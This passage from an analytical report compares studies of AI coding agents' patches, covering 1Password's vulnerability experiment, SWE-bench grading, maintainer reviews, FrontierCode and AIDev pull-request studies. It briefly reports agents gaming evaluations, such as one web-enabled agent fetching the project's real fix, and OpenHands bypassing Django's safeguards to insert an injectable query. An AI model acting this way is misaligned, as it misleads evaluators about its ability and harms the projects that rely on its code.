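The tested models also graded the patches, which was risky because a model that misses a fault when writing a patch may miss it again when grading one. flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that the paper itself documents this problem. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own reading only 65.9% of the time.

The graders missed an error in many of the Copy Fail patches. The kernel's maintainers had fixed this vulnerability by reverting an earlier change, but their revert contained an off-by-one error (a miscount by one), which they corrected in the next commit. The researchers gave the graders the revert as the reference answer, without the correction. Of the 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders noticed it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of all patches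 that introduced a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8.2%.

The Chrome bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the bug into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these patches as clean.

Both errors made the patches look better than they were, so the true share of clean fixes is probably below 26% and the true share of regressions is probably above 25%. flyingpenguin fairly criticises the abstract and the blog post for giving the headline figures without these corrections. It also accuses 1Password of deliberate disinformation, but that seems unlikely because the researchers described the errors in their own paper and released all 6,480 patches for others to check.

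Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic slips, overlooks relevant earlier work and calls comments from three industry colleagues "peer review". These problems are reasons to treat the paper's details with caution, but they don't show whether its figures are too high or too low.

### Limits on the agents

Another critic, the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that the experiment had limited the agents' performance. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the firm's September review. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and the researchers left both models on their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack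 supplied with the task.

Trail of Bits itself says 86% is far too generous as a success rate, since a patch can block one attack without repairing the fault. The figure also covers only about half of the patches in the study. Still, it is much higher than the 48.4% that the graders thought had closed the hole completely. This gap would make sense if the agents often blocked the route they had been shown but missed a parallel one, a pattern 1Password's researchers had also noticed.

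Trail of Bits is not a neutral party. Hussain, who used to work there, notes that the company was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and that the paper's authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. The paper includes a case study that criticizes two Patch the Planet patches.

The misleading prompts can't explain most of the low score, because even the agents with entirely correct guidance produced clean fixes only 31% of the time. The ban on testing and the default settings may have mattered more. 1Password now acknowledges that its constraints, including cost limits and default tool settings, may have limited the agents. It suggests testing next whether stronger verification would change the results.

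1Password updated the study on 26 October 2026, mainly by narrowing its claims. The paper's title now refers to "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities" instead of "Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches". Yamashita's summary of the revised version still gives the same headline figures, 26.0% for clean fixes and 4.5% for new vulnerabilities, so the total still omits most of the off-by-one errors in the kernel patches.

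The updated page also states the researchers' original hypothesis differently. In the August paper, they expected the models to fail or add a vulnerability more than 30% of the time, and the results support this. According to the page, they expected a success rate above 67%, which the results contradict.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers only complex repairs. Li and Paxson found that most security fixes written by people change only one file, so the 26% can't be generalized to all security fixes, let alone to ordinary bug fixes.

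Six vulnerabilities are also a small sample, however many patches the agents write for each. 1Password says the clean-fix rate varied considerably between them. An average of 26% could, for example, come from a rate of 80% on one vulnerability and 15% on each of the others. The margin of error would be about 1 percentage point if the 6,080 patches were independent, but patches for the same vulnerability tend to fail in the same way. If the rates for the six typically differed from their average by 20 points (an invented figure), the margin of error for complex vulnerabilities in general would be about 21 points.

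The study also has no human comparison group, so we don't know how many first drafts would have been clean if programmers had fixed the same six holes from the same prompts. flyingpenguin notes that the human fix was faulty in both codebases where the paper allows one to be checked. One was the kernel revert, and the other was a repair to the web server freenginx that let a client crash the program. Two cases can't establish a human failure rate, but they show that experts also get difficult repairs wrong.

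*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 20,000 software issues that compared AI patches with human ones. In that analysis, Llama 3.3 introduced new vulnerabilities at nearly nine times the rate of human developers. Llama 3.3 is much older than the models 1Password used, and it worked without an agent's tools.

The models in 1Password's experiment are also no longer the strongest. CyberScoop noted that the researchers did not test Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which their makers describe as much better at security work. The 26% figure comes from two models under particular conditions, and newer models may do better.

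### Other tests of AI security patches

Al-Maamari's own experiment, published in March 2026, gave a similar headline figure under very different conditions. A version of Google's Gemini Flash (the paper gives it as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in others) received vulnerable Java code, the category of the flaw and a short instruction to fix it. It could not run the code or see the rest of the project. It made five attempts at each of 64 vulnerabilities, and Al-Maamari discarded one attempt because of a timeout.

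Of the remaining 319 patches, 79 (24.8%) compiled, stopped a working exploit and passed the project's tests. Another 13.2% did not compile, a mistake that an agent with a compiler could have noticed and corrected. A further 10.3% passed all the ordinary tests but left the hole open, so they might well have got through a project's usual checks.

The largest group, 51.4%, failed both the exploit test and the project's tests. Most of the damage to working features was slight at worst, since the median patch passed 99.9% of the project's tests and three quarters passed at least 96.8%. Some of these failures may not have been regressions. If a project's tests include one for the vulnerability, a patch that leaves the hole open will fail that test even if it breaks nothing.

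Only one of the 80 patches that closed the hole failed a project test. In 1Password's experiment, the graders found unwanted changes in more than 40% of the patches that closed the hole. Simpler repairs may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that 1Password's graders could object to any change in behaviour, while Al-Maamari counted only changes that an existing test covered.

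Al-Maamari's results also suggest that the success rate depends heavily on which vulnerabilities are chosen. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but none of the input-validation flaws, although both figures are based on only eight vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. It also tended to do worse when the human fix was larger, which supports the view that 1Password's selection of complex repairs lowered its success rate.

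Al-Maamari concludes that better prompts are unlikely to make the failed patches succeed, because almost none came close. But the scoring could hardly have recorded a near miss, since it gave a patch no credit for security unless it stopped the exploit, and better prompts did help in 1Password's experiment.

Two later tests covered a wider range of bugs, and the agents did better. Wheeler reports on PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks based on vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The researchers tried to stop agents from reciting fixes from memory, and checked both that the fault was gone and that the software still worked. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and all the agents failed on the same 67. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs from 84 projects. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash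 about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time.

| Test | Vulnerabilities | Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6, all complex | Graders found the hole closed and nothing else harmed | 26.0% |
| Al-Maamari | 64 in Java | Compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests | 24.8% |
| PatchBench, reported by Wheeler | 213 tasks in C and C++ | Fault removed and software still working | 59% (best agent) |
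| Northwestern, reported by Pogorelec | 112 in C, C++, Go and Rust | Passed the maintainers' tests for the fix | About 61% (newest Claude tested) |

The better result at Northwestern probably isn't due to a stronger model. The 61% matches the figure Pogorelec reports for Claude Opus 4.7, one version older than the Claude model 1Password used. Differences in the bugs, the grading and the instructions are more likely causes. On the C and C++ bugs, telling the agents how to build and test the software raised their success rate by 20 points. Some agents also found the answer, including one with web access that fetched the project's own fix within its first four tool calls.

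A patch can stop a crash and still cause a regression, as one fault in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, shows. The maintainers corrected the faulty logic. An AI-style alternative reported an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also rejected calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both versions passed PHP's existing tests, and the alternative failed only the test that the maintainers had written for their fix.

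## AI patches that pass the tests but fail a maintainer's review

Security repairs are a small part of fixing software. The best-known test of AI on ordinary bugs is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. An AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and an automatic grader scores its patch. OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove tasks with unsuitable tests, and the 500 tasks they selected make up SWE-bench Verified.

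### How the grader works

The grader counts a patch as correct if it passes every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, which are meant to catch regressions, already pass on the old code and must keep passing. For the `show_report` function described earlier, a test that requests a deleted report would be fail-to-pass, because the original code crashes on that request. A test in which an owner opens an ordinary report would be pass-to-pass.

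But the grader doesn't run all of a project's tests. As Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, explain, it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Suppose the tests for `show_report` are in two files:

```text
test_reports.py        The original fix changed this file, so the grader runs it
    A deleted report gives "Not found"      fail-to-pass
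    An owner can open a report              pass-to-pass

test_permissions.py    The original fix left this file alone, so the grader skips it
    A stranger cannot open a report
```

The patch that deletes the ownership check passes both tests in the first file, so the grader marks it correct, even though the project already has a test that would have caught the security hole.

To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues took 877 patches that had passed the grader, written by three AI systems, and ran all the test files in each project. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the developers' own tests covered. One of them changed how Django, a toolkit for building websites, encodes session data, which is the information a site keeps about a visitor. It passed the selected tests but failed a test of the existing function for decoding that data.

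Most projects would run those tests before merging, so they would probably catch regressions like this one. Regressions that no existing test covers are harder to catch. Wang and colleagues looked for these by having an AI model try to write new tests on which the AI patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, the check misfired and rejected ordinary points too. Simplified, the two patches were:

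```diff
# AI patch
-if any(im(a) for a in coords):
+if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords):
     raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates")

# Developers' patch
-if any(im(a) for a in coords):
+if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
     raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates")
```

The developers corrected the check, while the AI system skipped it whenever evaluation was off. With evaluation off, the versions behave like this:

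| Version | Point (1, 2) | Point (i, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rejected | Rejected |
| AI patch | Accepted | Accepted |
| Developers' patch | Accepted | Rejected |

The bug report and the tests the grader ran covered only ordinary points. To see the problem in the diff, a reviewer would need to read the definition of `im` elsewhere in the library and understand why `im(a)` behaves incorrectly.

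Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often a sign that the bug report was vague. Of the 22 incorrect patches, they classed 11 as regressions and 6 as incomplete fixes. If the sample is typical, about 4% of all patches that passed the grader are regressions of this kind. Some of these may also be among the 7.8% that failed existing tests, so the two figures can't be added. Both figures describe AI systems from around 2024 and 2025.

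### What maintainers rejected

Tests can't measure everything that matters to a project, so METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review AI patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 reported problems, and the main analysis used only the pull requests that had passed the automatic grader. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

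METR included 47 human-written patches among the AI patches, without telling the maintainers which were which. The projects had merged all 47 years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The other rejections reflect differences in taste, changed standards or mistakes by the reviewers. METR adjusted for this by dividing every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

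After the adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the average scores:

```text
grader score − approval rate          = 34.9
grader score − approval rate / 0.68   = 24.2

approval rate             ≈ 23%
adjusted approval rate    ≈ 33%
grader score              ≈ 58%
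```

The maintainers would have merged roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR concludes that about half of the passing AI patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It remained when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. OpenAI points out that tests from a pull request can also reject valid patches, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 problems.

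The comparison between AI and human patches is not entirely fair. The human patches were finished versions, usually written with the help of reviewers' comments, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR says the result doesn't show that AI models can't pass review, and that better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

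### Rejections and regressions

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

| Reason | What it covers | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Verbose code, or code that ignores the project's conventions | Usually neither a regression nor an incomplete fix |
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't properly solve the problem, or has bugs | Often an incomplete fix |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages another part of the project | Regression |
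| Other | No documented reason | Unknown |

A maintainer who rejects a patch for clumsy style has not found a regression, so METR's result does not mean that half of AI patches break things. Code quality accounted for much of the difference between models. Maintainers approved Claude 4 Opus's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many of the problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's patches had only quality faults. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Claude models on quality.

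The category for broken code probably misses some regressions. Each rejection has only one main reason, so a patch that failed to solve the problem and also broke something else might appear only under core functionality. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic tests, because METR had loaded the patches into old versions of the code where those tools no longer worked. They could find a regression only by reading the patch and thinking through its effects, and the SymPy patch would have been hard to catch that way.

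### New security holes

A larger study, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025), used SWE-bench to look for one kind of regression, new security holes, in patches by developers and AI systems, and compared the two. Its main experiment used Llama 3.3, an open Meta model that is now far behind the best, on 21,294 problems. These included the SWE-bench test set and about 19,000 similar problems that the benchmark's creators had set aside for training. The model received each bug report and the files that the developers had changed, and rewrote those files in full.

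Sajadi and colleagues used three programs to scan the files for dangerous code patterns before and after each patch. If at least two of the programs raised new alerts in the same file, a researcher checked the alerts by hand. Llama's patches triggered 1,440 new alerts, of which 135 were judged plausible vulnerabilities. The developers' patches triggered almost as many alerts, 1,398, but only 12 were judged plausible vulnerabilities.

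The ratio of Llama's confirmed vulnerabilities to the developers' is about 11 to 1, which replaces the "nearly nine times" that Al-Maamari cited from an earlier version of the same study. But both rates were low. Llama introduced a confirmed vulnerability on 0.6% of the problems, and developers did so on 0.06%.

The study also covers OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano model and four agent systems, all on the 2,294 problems in the test set. At least three of the agent systems ran on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are also old models.

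| Source of patches | New vulnerabilities | Problems affected | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (agent) | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 | 0.35% |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover (agent) | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb (agent) | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |

Apart from OpenHands and Llama, these counts are too close to the developers' to show a difference. Three problems accounted for 35 of the 44 vulnerabilities from OpenHands, and for one of them it produced a patch more than 500,000 lines long, which no maintainer would merge. In another case, the task was to fix a faulty database query in Django. The developers removed a sorting instruction from the query, but OpenHands bypassed Django's usual safeguards and wrote its own database command. It inserted field names directly into the command,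 so an attacker could use a malicious field name to run other commands.

The low rates partly reflect the method. These scanners are good at spotting operations such as running a user's text as code, but would probably miss a deleted ownership check like the one in `show_report`. Requiring two scanners to agree removes false alarms, but also removes more real vulnerabilities. The study also counts patches whether or not they fixed the bug, and the four agent systems solved only 22% to 34% of the problems, so ordinary tests would have stopped some of the vulnerable patches. The developers' patches had already been through review.

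### Code that works but runs slowly

A patch can also give the right answers but slow the program down. *Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed, memory use and processor load of code from four older AI coding tools: GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Even correct code was often less efficient than a human solution.

In one task, the tools had to write a function that finds a number's prime factors. DeepSeek-Coder's version tries every possible divisor up to the number itself. The human version stops at the square root, because if no smaller divisor has worked by then, what remains must be prime. For the prime number 1,000,003, the AI version loops about a million times and the human version about a thousand. Both would pass tests that only check the factors of small numbers.

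Li and colleagues use "performance regression" to mean AI code that is slower than a human solution. Most of their tasks asked for a new function, so there was no earlier version to compare with the AI code. A regression in the usual sense would occur if an agent replaced an efficient function with an inefficient one while fixing a bug. The study therefore shows one way AI patches could cause regressions that tests miss, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

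Li and colleagues traced the slowness to inefficient algorithms, loops, function calls and uses of the programming language. Showing the models examples of these mistakes usually helped. Asking them to reason step by step did not help consistently and sometimes made the code slower.

### Regressions over a long series of changes

All the tests described so far judge one patch at a time, but a project merges hundreds, and a small risk per patch adds up. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on longer stretches of maintenance. It used 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects, with an average of 71 commits and 233 days between the versions in each pair. Each model had to change the earlier version so that it passed the later version's tests.

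In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent looked at the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another agent changed the code to meet them. Chen and colleagues counted a regression whenever a change made a passing test fail. Most models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

These results sound worse than the rates for single patches, but they may be consistent with them. Suppose every task took 20 rounds and each round carried the same independent risk of a regression:

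```text
Half of tasks free of regressions:      1 − 0.50^(1/20) = 3.4% risk per round
A quarter of tasks free of regressions: 1 − 0.25^(1/20) = 6.7% risk per round
```

The real risk per round was probably higher, especially for the strong models, which often finished early and so had fewer rounds to break something. A round could also involve more work than an ordinary bug fix. Still, the calculation shows how a model that breaks something in only one change out of 20 or 30 can be very likely to break something at least once over a few months of maintenance.

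The rules of the experiment made regressions more likely. Chen and colleagues prohibited the agent that wrote the code from running tests, so it could not notice and undo a breakage before the round ended. Agents working on real projects can usually run tests. The study also has no human comparison. The developers who made the original 71 commits may have broken tests too, but nobody counted how many.

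Chen and colleagues also compared the AI code with the developers' code on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the developers on a measure of surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on a measure of maintainability. Neat formatting is therefore weak evidence that a patch will be easy to maintain.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark of long-term maintenance, similarly found that the performance of 12 leading models fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when each task built on the results of earlier ones. An early mistake can spoil later work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models made more mistakes per task.

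### Mergeability in late 2026

The models in METR's study are now more than a year old, and SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a replacement that tests directly whether a project's maintainer would merge the patch. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

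Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, is a harder version. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Any other patch's score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one part of the code when similar code nearby has the same fault, and the agent has to fix both. Liu and colleagues found that human developers working on the Linux kernel also made the mistake of fixing only the reported fault.

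| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The stricter version separates the models much more clearly. Kimi K3 is 28 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on it, compared with about 10 points on the older version. The highest score so far is Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%, reported on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

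These scores differ from the share of patches that a maintainer would accept, because a patch that passes every blocking criterion can still lose marks on the others. At least 49.1% of Claude Fable 5.2's patches must therefore have passed every blocking criterion, and the true share is probably higher. The failures also include problems other than regressions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the maintainers' criteria for that version cover correct behaviour, safety from regressions, clean style and the project's conventions, and the overall score combines them.

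FrontierCode also lacks a human baseline like METR's, in which maintainers approved 68% of human patches. People might not score close to 100% on FrontierCode either. Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the projects' original merged fixes had overlooked, and in 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged fix. One merged fix contained a security vulnerability, which an AI agent found during the review and Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

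## Agent contributions merged on GitHub

Benchmarks can't show what happens after a project merges an agent's patch and people start to rely on it. Most research on that question uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025.

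AIDev covers pull requests from five agents, identified by traces such as Codex's "codex/" branch names and Devin's own account. Codex opened 87% of the pull requests and Claude Code fewer than 1%. Many of the repositories are tiny, so researchers usually keep only those with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). That leaves about 33,600 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories. AIDev also includes a smaller set of human pull requests for comparison.

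### Equal samples from agents and people

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues started with 489 popular Python projects from the AIDev dataset. These projects had merged or rejected 220,612 pull requests since the agents came out, including 9,428 from agents. The researchers divided the time between each project's first and latest agent pull request into quarters and drew equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each quarter, for a total of 2,275 of each kind. They counted a pull request as bug-introducing if the SZZ algorithm traced a later bug fix back to any of its commits.

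In every quarter, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones had introduced a bug. The gaps were small:

| Quarter | p-value | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, and only the fourth quarter's is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cramér's V measures the strength of a relationship on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues classify all four values as negligible.

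That label can hide a gap that maintainers would care about. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their rates is

**gap = 2 × V × √(r × (1 − r))**

where r is the average of the two rates. If 10% of all the pull requests had introduced a bug (an invented figure), the fourth quarter's V of 0.068 would mean a gap of about 4 percentage points, or roughly 8% for agents and 12% for people. The first quarter's gap would be less than 1 point. So the results are compatible with near equality, but also with a noticeable advantage for the agents in some periods.

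Errors in SZZ make any real difference between the groups look smaller. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which their version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. If 5% of human pull requests and 8% of agent ones really introduced a bug, and SZZ wrongly flagged pull requests equally often in both groups, it would flag about 8.6% of the human pull requests and 10.6% of the agent ones. A true ratio of 1.6 would then look like 1.2. But errors that are equally common in both groups can't make the worse group look like the better one, so they don't explain why the agents' results were slightly better.

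The agents' rate also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents improved and developers learned to use them. But people had also had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, so the rate would have fallen even if nothing had improved.

The agent pull requests changed about as many lines overall as the human ones, so size doesn't explain the result either. They also received slightly more comments on average (2.24 against 1.54), although the median was 1 for both.

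### A census of agents' commits

Khosravani and Mockus looked for agents in commits, which reveals many agents that never open a pull request. They searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million code repositories, and compared Claude Code and two open-source agents, OpenHands and Aider, with the people working on the same projects.

To estimate how often agents introduce bugs, they used a rough version of SZZ. For each bug fix written by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. They then calculated

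**ratio = share of human bug fixes that came directly after an agent's commit ÷ agent's share of all commits in the project**

Suppose an agent made 30% of a project's commits, but only 10% of the human bug fixes came directly after one of them. The ratio would be 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that people's bug fixes followed the agent's commits exactly as often as one would expect by chance. Khosravani and Mockus also counted reverts, in which a project undoes a commit:

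| Agent | Bug-fix ratio | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.33 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.56 | 0.17% | 0.90% |

The ratio of 0.33 does not mean that Claude Code introduces a third as many bugs as a person. The commit directly before a fix often has nothing to do with the bug. The index was also missing 15% to 46% of the commits from the later period, so the previous commit on record was often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality.

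In a comparison on 357 cases, the method and ordinary SZZ agreed 99% of the time on whether a person or an AI was responsible. But the two methods attributed only 2.0% and 1.1% of the cases to an AI, or about seven and four. Almost all of the agreement was therefore about human commits, so it provides little evidence of how well the method identifies faulty agent commits.

The revert rates are easier to interpret, because a revert shows that someone wanted the change gone. They favour Claude Code and Aider but not OpenHands. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people often use OpenHands in new projects, where they try things and discard them. However, revert rates exclude regressions that a project fixes with a new patch, and they include some reverts unrelated to regressions.

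Khosravani and Mockus also found that in 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after the project adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. They think developers were giving the agent more bugs to fix. They reject the other explanation, that the agent was creating more bugs, because of the low bug-fix ratios, which are their weakest measure.

### More follow-up fixes for agents

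*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a different method and got a less favourable result. It checked whether merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. In AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, the researchers looked for later pull requests that AIDev labelled as fixes and that edited at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, then judged whether each one repaired the earlier change. One of the researchers checked fixes that the model had accepted and found that 90% were genuine.

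Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 merged agent pull requests (3.68%) needed a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%), a difference of a little over one per 100. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39, so the real difference in odds could be slight or more than twofold.

These fixes include repairs to bugs in new features and to incomplete fixes, so 3.68% is not a regression rate. The gap may also partly reflect how people work with agents. Someone using an agent may merge first and ask for a correction the next day, which this study would count as a follow-up fix, while a developer writing code by hand may correct the mistake before merging. About half of the fixes in both groups came within a week.

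For pull requests opened by an agent, the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes and people opened 27.4%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes for human pull requests.

This pattern casts further doubt on the census ratios, because Khosravani and Mockus counted only bug fixes written by people. Suppose agents and people were equally likely to introduce bugs, but people fixed 27.4% of the agents' bugs and 89.1% of other people's. The ratio would be 27.4/89.1, or 0.31, for an agent with very few of a project's commits, and 0.39 for an agent with 30% of them. The ratios for Claude Code and OpenHands fall within that range. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence that the agents' commits introduced fewer bugs, though this doesn't show that the quality was equal, because the two percentages come from other projects and mostly other agents.

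### Breaking changes in maintenance work

The type of task also matters. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which alter a program in a way that can stop other code from working with it. For example, a developer might add a required language setting to the `show_report` function:

```diff
-def show_report(user, name):
+def show_report(user, name, language):
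```

Any code that still calls the function with only a user and a name will now crash. Ferdous and colleagues wrote a tool that detects 17 patterns of this kind and ran it on Python files from AIDev pull requests. Their sample was not limited to merged ones. The tool found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's, but the results varied by task:

| Task | Agents | People |
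|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents made more breaking changes than people when refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and when doing chores (routine upkeep), but only about half as many when fixing bugs.

Some breaking changes are deliberate, and others affect functions that nobody else uses. A developer adding a major feature may well redesign the functions around it. A breaking change during refactoring is more likely to be a mistake, since refactoring is supposed to leave everything working as before. The agents' higher rate of breaking changes when refactoring is therefore more worrying than people's higher rate when adding features.

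The overall comparison also depends on a few very large human pull requests. Human pull requests contained an average of 36 file changes, compared with about five for agents. Among pull requests with any breaking changes, human ones had around ten and agent ones had one or two. The share of pull requests with a breaking change was 21% for humans and 11% for agents. This measure still favours the agents, but the human pull requests were much larger and so had many more chances to break something.

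### Warnings from scanners and AI reviewers

Other studies look for suspicious code, whether or not it has caused trouble. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic code checkers before and after about 302,600 commits by AI coding tools in more than 6,000 repositories and found 484,366 new issues. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the issues tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code.

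Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail, accounted for 89.3% of these issues, so most were not regressions. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer issues.

One of its examples, however, is a clear regression. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a performance test with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The test crashed when it reached that line, so running it would have exposed the mistake. A maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later.

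Issue counts also depend on the size of the change. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 bug-fix pull requests that agents wrote and Python projects merged. Some agents seemed to introduce many more issues than others, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much code each agent changed.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real users' sessions with coding agents, includes "vibe-coded" commits, in which an agent wrote nearly all the code. The scanner Semgrep flagged new vulnerabilities in these commits at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits. But Semgrep's alerts are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and hand checks by Sajadi and colleagues showed that a ratio of alerts can differ greatly from the ratio of real vulnerabilities.

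In *Trust but Verify?* (2026), Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala used two AI models to look for risky settings in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev and found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests. But they deliberately chose files where risky settings are common, such as files that control automatic builds, and had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

Of the risky settings, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside software a project relies on. Typically, a build file identified a tool by a label such as "v4" instead of an exact version. Whoever controls the tool can later attach that label to different code, which the project will then run automatically. This is a risk, but it is a security regression only if the project was safer before the change.

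In *Our new report* (2025), the most widely quoted comparison, CodeRabbit announced that AI code creates 1.7 times more problems. The company, which sells an AI code review tool, compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't. It counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second.

These issues are review comments, not regressions. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as common in the AI group, and confusing code was more than three times as common. Logic and correctness faults, which are more relevant to regressions, were 75% more common, but a reviewer's objection doesn't prove that anything broke. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request, so larger AI changes would have raised the AI group's count. It acknowledges that some of the supposedly human pull requests may have involved AI.

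### Why the results differ

The studies measure quite different things:

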